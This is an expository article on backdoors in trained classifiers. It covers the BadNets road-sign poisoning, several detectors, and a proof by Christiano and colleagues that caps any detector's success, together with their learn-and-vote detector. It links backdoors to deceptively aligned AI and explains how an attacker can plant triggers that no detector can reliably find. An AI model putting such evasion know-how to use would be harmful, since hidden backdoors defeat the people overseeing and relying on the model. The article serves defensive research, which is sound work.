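# Limits on detecting backdoors in trained classifiers

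## Backdoors, detectors and the game used to study them

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, such as "stop" or "speed limit" to a photograph of a road sign. Modern classifiers learn from examples, and many users pay a cloud service to train one or download a finished model. This lets an outsider plant a backdoor, which is a change that makes the classifier mislabel inputs with some rare feature, called the trigger, while it behaves normally on almost all others. A detector is any procedure meant to catch such a change. Engineers have built many detectors, and theorists have proved upper limits on how well even the best possible one could do. They state these limits as results about a game between an attacker and a defender, so the limits depend on the rules of the game.

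Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They started with a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note pasted on each sign, and labelled these copies as speed limits. They trained one network with a yellow square as the sticker, one with a picture of a bomb and one with a picture of a flower. On clean images, the three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without these copies. They classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limits 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the time. The team then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit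 with 95% confidence.

A customer who tests such a network on clean photographs will see roughly the same accuracy as with an honest supplier's network. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner, the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17%. Ordinary testing will not find a backdoor like that, which is why researchers began to study detection as a separate problem.

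### Three detection tasks

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the trained model, or in the inputs the model receives after deployment.

Defenders can inspect the training data to find and remove poisoned examples. Poisoned images often leave a mark in the network's internal representation of its inputs. The spectral-signatures method, one of many surveyed in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds the main direction that separates poisoned representations from clean ones and removes the outliers. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes that this kind of filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy poisoning. It also does little against an attacker who edits the model's weights after training, since the training data may then contain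 nothing suspicious.

In whole-model detection, a defender has a finished model and wants to know whether it contains a backdoor. For each label, Neural Cleanse, an early and influential method, searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs into that label. If one label needs an unusually small change, that change is probably a trigger. DFBScanner, a recent detector introduced in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), doesn't run the model. It looks for odd patterns in the weights of the final layer, which takes about a millisecond. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, it caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. *DeBackdoor* (2025) addresses a defender with much less access, a developer who can run the model on any input but doesn't have its training data and cannot see its internals.

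Runtime detection tests whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor, without settling whether the model as a whole contains one. STRIP, for example, perturbs the incoming image in many ways and compares the model's predictions. Predictions for an ordinary image vary as the perturbations damage it, but predictions for an image with a strong trigger tend to stay on the attacker's label, which reveals the trigger. Yu and colleagues point out that runtime methods often fail to distinguish errors caused by a trigger from ordinary model uncertainty.

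Detection rates such as 97% measure performance against known attacks that the testers chose to include. They do not guarantee success against an attacker who knows how the detector works and designs around it. Abbasi and colleagues list such adaptive attackers as a weakness of nearly every family of defence they cover. A cap is an upper bound on the success of every possible detector against the worst attacker that the rules permit. A detector can therefore score high on a benchmark even when the cap is low.

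### The rules of the game

The main game used to study backdoor detection comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the theory conference ITCS in 2025. Its four authors did the work at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley and were interested in an analogy between backdoors and AI systems that behave well only in training. They chose runtime detection because earlier cryptographic work had produced backdoors that no efficient defender can find from the model alone. They also argue that runtime detection is enough when the attacker can modify the model only once, because a defender who screens inputs in effect modifies the model once more after the attacker has finished.

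Inputs in the game are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and every classifier outputs 0 or 1. Both players know a class F of functions, which might be all decision trees up to a certain size or all the functions that one network can compute under different weights. The original function and the backdoored function must both belong to F. Gu and colleagues' attacker faced the same kind of constraint, having to hide the backdoor inside an architecture the customer had specified, without adding a second network to recognise the sticker.

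Play runs as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection strategy, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
4. A fair coin toss settles which pair goes to the defender: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
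5. The defender accepts the pair as clean or rejects it as backdoored.

The attacker's choice in step 3 has to meet two conditions. Christiano and colleagues call f* ε-valid if

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The backdoored function may differ from the original with probability at most ε, and it must differ on the trigger. Suppose D is uniform over 1,000 inputs and ε is 0.003. Then f* may change the label of at most three of those inputs, and x* has to be one of them. A smaller ε restricts the attacker more. The condition also rules out common inputs as triggers, because if x* alone has probability greater than ε under D, any function that changes its label breaks the first condition.

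Write (f′, x′) for whichever pair arrives. The defender then has:

- the complete description of f′, which makes this a white-box game;
- the input x′ and the label f′(x′);
- the number ε, and the number δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence the strategy is supposed to reach;
- an example oracle, which on each request draws a new input from D and returns it with the label that f′ gives it.

The defender can read every weight of the model and draw as many typical inputs as time permits. But the oracle labels those inputs with f′, the function under suspicion, so a defender holding f* can never be certain that a label comes from f. The defender also gets only samples from D, not a description of it.

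If the pair is (f, x), the defender wins by accepting. If the pair is (f*, x*), the defender wins by rejecting. The defender also wins, whatever the answer, if the pair is (f*, x*) and f* is not ε-valid. This rule prevents the attacker from winning by handing over a function with no backdoor. An attacker with no valid f* available therefore loses whenever the pair is (f*, x*). In a class where no two functions lie within ε of each other, a defender who always accepts wins every time.

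The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The strategy is chosen first, so the same one has to work for every distribution D and every original function f. Its probability of winning is averaged over the draw of x*, assuming the attacker picks the most damaging f* for each x*. The strategy may be randomized. Random guessing wins at least half the time, so the open question for any class is how far above 1/2 a strategy can get.

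The road-sign attack fits this scheme loosely. D is the range of street scenes a car normally encounters, f is the honest network, f* is the poisoned one, and x* is a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker. The fit is loose because Gu and colleagues chose their sticker, and it worked on many photographs, whereas the attacker in the game has to accept a single input drawn at random as the trigger.

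### Why the trigger is random, and why it comes after f

An attacker would win too easily if they could choose the trigger, or even if they could see a random trigger before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a simple class F, which consists of the indicator functions of all 2ⁿ inputs, with D uniform. The indicator function I_a outputs 1 on input a and 0 on every other input.

If the rules change so that the attacker sees x* first, the attacker can use the indicator of x* as the original function, draw an input b at random, and use I_b as the backdoored function f*. (If b equals x*, the attacker keeps I_b as the backdoored function and uses the indicator of a different random input as the original.) The two functions disagree on exactly two inputs, one of which is x*, so f* is valid as long as ε is at least 2/2ⁿ, which is about two in a million for 20-bit inputs.

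In both the clean and backdoored cases, the defender receives the indicator of a uniformly random input, along with a second, independent random input. In the backdoored case, these inputs are b and x*, respectively. Because the two cases have exactly the same probability distribution, every detector wins with probability at most 1/2, however much computation it uses.

The original function treats x* as special, and the attacker creates the "backdoored" function by removing that special treatment. From the pair alone, a defender cannot distinguish this from the ordinary case in which x* was never special. An attacker who can choose any trigger is at least as strong, since they can draw x* from D and use the same strategy.

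In the proper order, the attacker must commit to f = I_a before x* is drawn, which breaks the symmetry. With D still uniform, x* almost certainly differs from a, so f(x*) = 0. The backdoored function must then give x* the label 1, and the only function in the class that does so is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore catch it by rejecting whenever f′(x′) = 1. This rule fails only if the input drawn (a fresh one in the clean case, x* in the backdoored case) equals a. That has probability 1/2ⁿ in either case, so the defender wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The class, the distribution and the allowance ε are unchanged, so the defender's chance of winning rises from 1/2 only because x* is drawn after f is chosen instead of before.

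### Shattered sets, witnesses and VC dimension

The defender's rule for indicator functions worked because the class is so limited that the attacker had only one way to change a label, and that way was conspicuous. Richer classes give the attacker more options. The usual measure of richness in learning theory is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

A finite set S of inputs can be labelled with 0s and 1s in 2^|S| ways. The class F shatters S if, for every such labelling, some function in F produces it. That function is called a witness for the labelling. A labelling can have many witnesses, since they can differ outside S. The VC dimension of F, written d, is the size of the largest set that F shatters.

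Threshold functions on a line, for example, have VC dimension 1. The function with threshold t outputs 1 on every number at or above t and 0 on every number below it. Any single point is shattered, because a threshold to its left labels it 1 and a threshold to its right labels it 0. No pair of points is shattered, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0. On the points 1, 2 and 3, thresholds produce only four of the eight possible labellings: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The class of all functions on those three points produces all eight and has VC dimension 3.

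This difference affects which backdoors an attacker can insert. Suppose the original function f is a threshold with labels 001 and the trigger is the point 1. Changing only that label would give 101, which no threshold produces, so the attacker must also change the label of the point 2, giving 111. If all three points are equally likely, this doubles the disagreement between f and f*, which may then exceed ε. In the class that shatters the three points, the attacker can flip any one label without changing the others, because the class contains a function for every labelling. For the same reason, the labels of two of the points give no information about the label of the third.

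The class of indicator functions also has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input but no pair, since no indicator outputs 1 on both. No class with more than one function has a smaller VC dimension, yet under the wrong order of play, an attacker who sees the trigger first can hold every detector to a success probability of 1/2. Under the proper order, VC dimension does determine the outcome, and Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can approach certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

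### How well any test can separate two distributions

Every limit on detection relies on a basic fact about telling two probability distributions apart. Let P and Q be distributions over the same set of outcomes. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of |P(z) − Q(z)| over all outcomes z. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome.

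Suppose a fair coin toss selects P or Q, someone draws an outcome from the selected distribution, and a test has to name the distribution. Any test without randomness of its own amounts to a set A of outcomes on which it answers "Q". It is right with probability 1 − P(A) when the source is P and with probability Q(A) when the source is Q. Its overall chance of success is

½(1 − P(A)) + ½Q(A) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

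Randomising the test does not help, because a randomised test's success rate is an average of the success rates of deterministic tests. The best test reaches the bound by answering "Q" on exactly the outcomes that are more likely under Q than under P.

For example, let P be one toss of a fair coin and Q one toss of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.3, so no test can be right more than 65% of the time. Answering "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails achieves 65%, because it is right half the time with the fair coin and 80% of the time with the biased one.

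In the backdoor game, P is the distribution of (f, x) and Q is the distribution of (f*, x*). The oracle's samples do not increase the TV distance between P and Q, because they depend only on D, which is the same in both cases, and on f′, which the defender already has in full. In the indicator example with the trigger revealed early, P and Q are the same, so the TV distance is 0 and the bound is 1/2.

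The bound gives no useful cap on the defender's win rate for one fixed f. The functions f and f* are different, so a test built around that particular f could compare f′ with it and never err, and TV is 1. But the defender has to choose a strategy before the attacker picks f, which protects the attacker. A proof can therefore let the attacker draw f at random from some collection of functions and compute TV for the resulting pairs. Christiano and colleagues justify this step by noting that a strategy's worst-case performance can be no better than its average-case performance. If a strategy wins 60% of the time on average over the collection, it wins at most 60% of the time against some function in the collection.

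The formula (1 + TV)/2 leaves out the defender's automatic wins under the forfeit rule, which occur whenever the pair is (f*, x*) and f* is not ε-valid. If the attacker's method fails to produce a valid function with probability q, these wins raise the cap by at most q/2.

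## The shattered-set attack and the cap it puts on any detector

Christiano and colleagues prove that no detection strategy for a class of VC dimension d can guarantee a win probability above

max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

For any defender strategy, the attacker can choose D, f and f* so that the strategy does no better than this figure, even if the defender has unlimited computing time. The attack requires only that the class has a shattered set.

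### The simplest version of the attack

Let S be a set of d inputs that F shatters, which means that F contains a function that produces each of the 2^d possible labellings of S. The attacker makes D uniform over S, keeps one such function as the witness for each labelling, and picks f at random from these witnesses. Given the trigger x*, the attacker returns the witness that agrees with f everywhere on S except at x*.

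Picking f at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each point. The attacker then reverses one of these labels, which is still equally likely to take either value. A defender who receives f* and x* therefore sees d fair coin tosses and a random point of S. Since f and a fresh input have the same distribution, the defender can't distinguish the two cases and wins half the time.

However, f* differs from f at a point of probability 1/d, so f* is ε-valid only if ε is at least 1/d. With d = 3 and ε = 0.25, every flip changes f at a point of probability 1/3, which exceeds ε. The attacker then forfeits whenever the coin toss selects the backdoored pair, and a defender who always accepts never loses. A theorem about stealthy backdoors has to cover small ε, so the attacker needs a different distribution.

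### The reserve point

The attacker can put probability at most ε on any point whose label they plan to flip. When ε is small, the probabilities of these points add up to less than 1, so the attacker has to put the rest on a point of S that will not be attacked, called the reserve point s.

1. The attacker takes a shattered set S of size d and sets aside one point s. The other d − 1 points are the target points.
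2. D gives each target point probability min(1/(d − 1), ε). Together the target points have probability p = min(1, (d − 1)ε), and s has the remaining 1 − p.
3. The attacker picks f at random from the 2^(d−1) witnesses that label s with 0.
4. If x* is a target point, f* is the witness that agrees with f on all of S except x*. If x* is s, the attacker hands over f unchanged.

When ε is below 1/(d − 1), each target point has probability exactly ε and s has the rest. When ε is 1/(d − 1) or more, the target points can share all the probability, and s has probability 0.

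If x* is a target point, f and f* disagree at x* and possibly at inputs outside S, which have probability zero. They therefore disagree under D with the probability of x*, which is at most ε, so f* is ε-valid. If x* is s, the attacker hands over a function with no backdoor, and the defender wins automatically. The attacker loses little by giving up on s, because flipping its label would change the function's output on an input drawn from D with probability 1 − p, which exceeds ε whenever ε is below 1/d.

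The reserve point s has to come from S because the attacker can't control labels elsewhere. If the leftover probability were on an input u outside S, the only functions in F that flip x* and keep the other labels on S might also change the label of u. Since u is very common, f* would then fail the validity test. When s is in S, shattering guarantees a witness that flips x* without changing the label of s. Reserving s uses one of the d shattered points, so the cap contains d − 1 instead of d. Any label at s would work in place of 0, provided f* repeats it, and fixing one only halves the number of witnesses to keep track of.

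### The proof

Let W be the set of 2^(d−1) witnesses. For a witness g in W and a target point x, let g^x be the member of W that differs from g on S only at x. Flipping the same label twice restores the original, so (g^x)^x = g. Therefore, for each target point x, W splits into disjoint pairs {g, g^x}.

Now suppose the trigger turns out to be the target point x. The attacker picked f before the draw, so f is still equally likely to be any member of W. For every g in W,

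P(f* = g, given x* = x) = P(f = g^x) = 1/2^(d−1).

The backdoored function is thus uniformly random over W, and this is true whichever target point was the trigger. If the trigger is s, then f* is f, which is also uniformly random. It follows that f* is independent of x*. Someone who knows f* and nothing else has learned nothing about where the flip took place. For every g in W and every x in S,

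P(f* = g and x* = x) = D(x)/2^(d−1),

and the same formula gives the probability that a clean pair consists of g and x. The pairs (f, x) and (f*, x*) have the same distribution, so their total variation distance is 0.

It remains to count wins. With probability 1 − p the input is s, and there the defender should accept. Accepting is correct if the pair is clean, and if the pair is (f*, x*) the defender wins by forfeit. With probability p the input is a target point. Let r be the average probability that the strategy rejects when it receives a target point. Since the two distributions match, r is the same number in the clean case and the backdoored case. The defender wins a clean round with probability 1 − r and a backdoored round with probability r, and the average of these is 1/2 for any r. So the overall win probability is at most

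(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2 = max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2).

This figure is an average over the random choice of f, so the strategy does no better than the cap against at least one witness in W. The attacker knows the strategy and starts from that witness. Only the choice of witness depends on the strategy, so the same S, s and D work against every defender.

On target points, the detector catches backdoors and raises false alarms at the same rate, r. A detector that catches 90% of the triggers there also rejects 90% of the clean pairs.

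The formula slightly overstates the cap on detectors when ε lies between 1/d and 1/(d − 1). In that range, the simplest version of the attack is valid and limits every detector to 1/2, but the formula gives a larger number. For example, it gives 2/3 when d = 3 and ε = 1/3. Christiano and colleagues wanted the answer only up to a constant factor, so a gap of this size does not matter for their purpose.

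### A worked case with three points

Half-space classifiers in the plane have VC dimension d = 3. Each one labels every point on one side of a line 1 and every point on the other side 0. In n dimensions, a flat surface replaces the line and the VC dimension is n + 1, a value listed in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues. The game uses bit strings as inputs, so each point is a pair of coordinates written in binary.

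Let s be the point (0, 0), a the point (1, 0) and b the point (0, 1). Four half-spaces label s with 0 and produce every combination of labels on a and b. Writing the labels in the order s, a, b and the coordinates as u and v, they are:

- 000, from the rule u + v > 2;
- 001, from the rule v > 1/2;
- 010, from the rule u > 1/2;
- 011, from the rule u + v > 1/2.

When ε = 0.25, the points a and b each have probability 0.25, s has probability 0.5, and p is 0.5. If the attacker starts from 000 and the trigger is a, the backdoored function is 010, so the attacker replaces the rule u + v > 2 with the rule u > 1/2. These rules disagree over a large part of the plane, but a is the only point with nonzero probability under D where they disagree.

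The table lists all twelve pairs the defender can receive. Each probability is the chance of that pair given the case the coin toss selected, clean or backdoored.

| Function received | Input received | Probability if clean | Original function if backdoored | Probability if backdoored | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | s | 0.125 | 000 (forfeit) | 0.125 | 1 |
| 000 | a | 0.0625 | 010 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
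| 000 | b | 0.0625 | 001 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 001 | s | 0.125 | 001 (forfeit) | 0.125 | 1 |
| 001 | a | 0.0625 | 011 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 001 | b | 0.0625 | 000 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 010 | s | 0.125 | 010 (forfeit) | 0.125 | 1 |
| 010 | a | 0.0625 | 000 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 010 | b | 0.0625 | 011 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 011 | s | 0.125 | 011 (forfeit) | 0.125 | 1 |
| 011 | a | 0.0625 | 001 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |
| 011 | b | 0.0625 | 010 | 0.0625 | 1/2 |

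The two probability columns are identical. The defender wins all four rows with input s, which have total probability 0.5, and half of the other eight, which also total 0.5. The cap is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which agrees with 1 − (3 − 1) × 0.25/2.

Two histories lead to the row where the defender holds 010 and the input a. In one, the attacker picked 010 and a was drawn as the fresh input. In the other, the attacker picked 000, a was drawn as the trigger, and the attacker flipped its label. Each history has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32, so the defender has no reason to favour either answer.

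### Larger classes

Half-spaces in ten dimensions have d = 11, which leaves ten target points and 1,024 witnesses. With ε = 0.02, each target point has probability 0.02, so their total probability p is 0.2 and s has probability 0.8. The cap is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90. With ε = 0.1, the ten target points have total probability 1, and the cap is 0.50. Raising ε further does not lower the cap, since guessing already achieves 1/2.

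A defender can reach the cap of 0.90 without catching a single valid backdoor, by accepting every pair. This wins all the clean rounds, which are half the total, and the 80% of backdoored rounds in which the trigger is s and the attacker forfeits, for a total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90. A defender who accepts s and rejects every target point also wins 90% of the time, catching every valid backdoor but wrongly rejecting 20% of clean pairs. The cap therefore measures how often the attacker has a usable trigger, and the defender can only guess when there is one.

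The cap depends on (d − 1)ε, so a class with a large VC dimension d is vulnerable to very small changes. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote to accompany the proofs, estimates that a neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters. On that estimate, the cap for an architecture with a million parameters is about 0.95 if the attacker may change the classifier's output on one input in ten million, by probability, and 1/2 if the attacker may change it on one in a million.

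### What a stronger defender would gain

The proof does not restrict how the defender turns the evidence into an answer. Even a detector that searches every function in F, or has unlimited running time, is still a rule that assigns a rejection probability to each pair. The clean and backdoored pairs occur with equal frequencies, so on target points every such rule is right half the time.

Inspecting the model doesn't help either. The defender has the complete description of f′, so they can compute its label on every input and identify which member of W it is. But each member of W is as likely to be a backdoored function as an original one.

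Further samples don't help the defender either, because the oracle labels them with f′. If the trigger appears among them, it has the flipped label, which agrees with what the defender already has.

A defender who also learns S, s, D, the list of witnesses and the attacker's whole procedure knows to accept s. On the target points, the defender can calculate the exact probability that the pair is clean, which is 50%.

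The defender lacks only one bit, the label that f gives to x′. With a trusted source for that label, the defender could decide every valid round by comparing it with f′(x′). The defender already knows f's labels on the rest of S, because f′ agrees with f there, but they don't help because a separate coin toss determined f's label at x′. The separate toss is possible because the class shatters S. If it did not, no function in the class would produce some labelings of S, and the labels of the other points could then restrict the label at x′.

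The detector for indicator functions exploited such a restriction when it rejected every input that f′ labelled 1. The same rule fails against the shattered-set attack because half the witnesses in W label any given target point 1, in both clean and backdoored rounds.

### One description for each labelling

So far we have treated a function and its description as the same thing, as Christiano and colleagues do in their proof. In their formal definition, however, a class is a rule that turns strings of bits into functions, and the defender receives the string. Several strings can describe the same function, and several functions can label S the same way but differ elsewhere. The choice of string or function could therefore reveal the attacker.

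In the example with three points, u > 1/2 and u > 0.6 both produce the labelling 010. Suppose an attacker uses u > 1/2 when 010 is the original function and u > 0.6 when it results from a flip. The labels on S have the same distribution in both cases, but a defender who reads the number in the rule wins every valid round. An attacker who built f* as a patch that runs f on every input except x* would make the same mistake more obviously.

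The attacker can solve this problem by choosing one description for each labelling before play starts and using it for both original and backdoored functions. For example, the attacker could use the alphabetically first string that produces the required labelling. Finding that string may take an enormous amount of computation, but the game doesn't limit how much the attacker can use. Choosing at random among several descriptions also works, provided the attacker chooses in the same way for both kinds of function.

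Because the descriptions are fixed, the attacker looks up f* as a different member of the class rather than adjusting the weights of f until one label changes. The weights of f* may have nothing in common with those of f, so f* need not look like an edited version of f. Backdoors made by further training or by poisoned data have no such guarantee, and a detector such as DFBScanner can pick up the traces they leave in the weights.

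### The same device in learning theory

Learning theorists used a heavy point and a set of light, shattered points long before anyone applied them to backdoors. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues wanted to know how many random examples a learner needs to reach an error rate of α. They gave one point of a shattered set probability 1 − 8α, divided the remaining 8α evenly among the other d − 1 points, and labeled those points at random. A learner with a small sample will probably miss at least half of the light points, and it can't infer their labels from the ones it has seen. They concluded that a reliable learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32α) examples, even with unlimited computing power.

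A learner can escape this bound by collecting more examples, but not if an attacker can tamper with the data, as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows. The attacker knows which test point the learner will face and may replace a fraction η of the n training examples. Each light point has probability η/2, so it appears about ηn/2 times in the training set. At least half the time it appears no more than ηn times, so the attacker can relabel every copy. The learner's data are then consistent with either label, and the true one was chosen by a coin toss. The paper derives an error rate of at least ηd/32, or 1/100 if that is smaller, for every training set of 1/η examples or more.

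In all three settings, the learner or defender lacks reliable evidence about one point's label, and because the set is shattered, the labels of the other points do not help determine it. The backdoor attacker needs the least effort to create this situation, because changing the function that generates the labels affects all later samples, whereas a poisoner has to overwrite every copy of a point in a finite data set.

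Hanneke and colleagues also deal with d = 1, where a shattered set has only one point. They take any two functions in the class that agree on one input and disagree on another, put most of the probability on the input where they agree, and choose between the two functions at random. The same construction works in the backdoor game, where Christiano and colleagues' formula gives a cap of 1 when d = 1, which is no restriction. Suppose D gives probability ε to the input where the two functions disagree and 1 − ε to the input where they agree, and the attacker swaps one function for the other when the rarer input is the trigger. By the same count as before, the cap is then 1 − ε/2.

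### A distribution built for the attack

This two-point attack on the indicator functions shows how much the defender's win rate depends on who chooses D. With 20-bit inputs, ε = 0.1 and a uniform D, a defender who rejects whenever the label is 1 loses about one round in a million. With the same functions and ε, the attacker can instead choose a D that gives input a probability 0.1 and input c probability 0.9. The attacker starts from the indicator of a and, whenever a is the trigger, replaces that function with the indicator of a third input, b. The defender then rejects a when the pair is clean and accepts it when the pair is backdoored, so the same rule loses every round in which a comes up and wins 90% overall. No strategy can guarantee more than 95% when the attacker can choose any D.

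The cap applies to the definition of a defendable class, which requires one strategy that works for every distribution D. A single bad distribution is therefore enough to prove the cap, and the attacker builds one around a shattered set. For d = 11 and 20-bit inputs, this distribution gives positive probability to at most 11 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. ARC describes the attacker's freedom to choose D as a worst-case assumption. Someone attacking a road-sign classifier, for example, can't choose which street scenes exist.

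The formula doesn't determine how well detection works for a particular natural distribution. Under the uniform distribution, for example, detection can be nearly perfect, as it is for indicator functions, or hopeless if the class is rich enough. When F contains every function on n bits, the whole input space is a shattered set, and the simplest version of the attack uses the uniform distribution itself. Each flip then changes the function with probability 1/2ⁿ, so no detector can do better than 1/2 for any ε ≥ 1/2ⁿ.

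Neural networks on natural data lie between these cases, and the VC dimension is a poor guide to where. ARC calls the VC bound on learning notoriously weak for neural networks, which in practice can learn better than it predicts. A network architecture may be able to produce every labelling of some set of a million inputs, but a well-trained network's label for one photograph of a stop sign is usually easy to predict from its labels for other such photographs. A defender can use that regularity to estimate what the original function would have output.

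## The learn-and-vote detector, and how close it comes to the cap

The defender can't look up the label that f gives to the suspect input x′, but can try to predict it from the labels of other inputs and compare the prediction with f′(x′). Christiano and colleagues build a detector that makes this prediction many times, from small samples of the model's own outputs, and takes a majority vote. They prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can use it to win against any attacker with probability at least

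max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

The 1/2 applies when 15dε exceeds 1/2, since the defender then does better by guessing. The shattered-set attack caps every detector's probability of winning at max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), so the learn-and-vote detector's probability of losing is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

### Predicting a label from examples

A prediction strategy receives a sample of inputs from D, labeled by f, and predicts f's label for one new input from D. Its error rate is the probability of a wrong prediction, averaged over the sample and the new input. In 1994, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a strategy whose error rate after m − 1 examples is at most d/m, for every class of VC dimension d, every f in the class and every D. For half-spaces in ten dimensions, where d = 11, a sample of 2,000 examples gives an error rate of at most 11/2001, or 0.55%.

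Their strategy builds a graph from all m inputs, which are the m − 1 examples and the new input. The graph has one vertex for each labelling that some function in F gives these inputs, and an edge joins two vertices if their labellings differ on exactly one input. The known labels of the examples match either a single vertex, which determines the prediction, or two vertices joined by an edge. The strategy gives every edge a direction before it looks at any labels. When two vertices remain, it predicts the label that the vertex at the head of the arrow gives the new input.

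This prediction is wrong when the true labelling is at the tail. If each of the m inputs took a turn as the new one, the number of mistakes would be the number of arrows leading out of the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always direct the arrows so that at most d lead out of any vertex. All m inputs come from D, so each is equally likely to be the new one, and the chance of a mistake is at most d/m.

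For threshold functions on a line, where d = 1, the graph is a path from the labelling with all 0s to the labelling with all 1s. Pointing every arrow towards the all-1s end means predicting 1 whenever the examples don't determine the new point's label. This prediction is wrong only if the new point is the largest of the m points whose true label is 0, which has probability at most 1/m.

The strategy's predictions for different inputs need not all match a single function in F. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) explains that this freedom lets the strategy avoid limits on learners that must choose a function from the class. Christiano and colleagues chose this strategy because a more ordinary learner would have added a logarithmic factor to their result.

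### The vote

Given f′ and x′, the detector works as follows.

1. It draws m − 1 inputs from D, with the labels that f′ gives them, and uses the prediction strategy to predict the label of x′.
2. It repeats this with fresh samples until it has r predictions.
3. It rejects the pair if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accepts it otherwise.

The samples are useful because f′ almost always agrees with f on typical inputs.

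A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input whose label the attacker has changed. The table shows both effects for d = 11 and ε = 0.0001, assuming the attacker uses the whole allowance ε.

| Examples per prediction | Error rate with f's own labels, at most | Chance that the sample includes a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.55% | 18.1% |
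| 20,000 | 0.055% | 86.5% |

With 20,000 examples each, most samples contain a changed label, so the vote is unreliable. With 2,000 each, about four samples in five contain only f's labels. A smaller ε lets the defender use larger samples, so this detector does better against rarer backdoors.

The proof bounds the chance of losing separately for clean and backdoored rounds. In a clean round, every example has its correct label, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, and the expected share of wrong predictions is also at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a is at least t with probability at most a/t. The share of wrong predictions therefore exceeds 1/2 with probability at most 2d/m.

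Taking more votes doesn't shrink this term, because all the predictions concern the same x′. Some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample, and most of the votes on those inputs will be wrong, so the detector depends on such inputs being rare.

In a backdoored round, a prediction can be wrong either because the sample contains a changed label or because the strategy would have mispredicted f(x*) even with f's own labels. The detector loses only if at least half of the predictions are wrong, in which case at least one of these two causes must apply to at least a quarter of all the predictions.

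- For mispredictions with f's own labels, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most 4d/m that they make up a quarter of the votes.
- For changed labels, the chance that a given sample contains one is at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues choose m to be the whole number just above 1/(5ε), which keeps this chance at or below 1/5. The samples are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, and it bounds the probability that a quarter of them contain a changed label by exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200).

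The 4d/m term depends on the order of play. The error rate d/m is an average over inputs from D, and it applies to x* because x* is drawn at random from D after the attacker has fixed f. An attacker who could pick the trigger would pick one of the hard inputs.

Clean and backdoored rounds are equally likely, so the detector wins with probability at least

1 − ½(2d/m) − ½(4d/m + exp(−r/200)) = 1 − 3d/m − ½exp(−r/200).

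Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε, and with enough votes the last term fits into the difference.

The argument uses only the average error of the prediction strategy. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that some choices of arrows give an optimal average error but leave samples with high error about as likely as Markov's inequality allows. That would matter to someone who trains one predictor and relies on it, but it doesn't weaken the detector's guarantee.

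### The gap between the guarantee and the cap

For d = 11 and ε = 0.0001, 1/(5ε) is 2,000, so m is 2,001. Apart from the exp(−r/200) term, the detector raises a false alarm in at most 1.10% of clean rounds and misses at most 2.20% of backdoored ones. With about 2,200 votes, which use 4.4 million examples, that term is small enough for an overall guarantee of 98.35%, compared with the cap of 99.95%.

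These percentages assume that half of all rounds contain a trigger. A deployed model might receive a million clean inputs for every trigger, and a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would then produce about 11,000 false alarms.

In the worked case, the detector is guaranteed to lose at most 1.65% of rounds, which is 33 times the 0.05% that any detector must lose under the cap. The ratio is 30d/(d − 1), which approaches 30 as d grows. For larger ε, the theorem leaves a wide range undecided, as these values for d = 11 show.

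| ε | Guarantee | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98.35% | 99.95% |
| 0.001 | 83.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.003 | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

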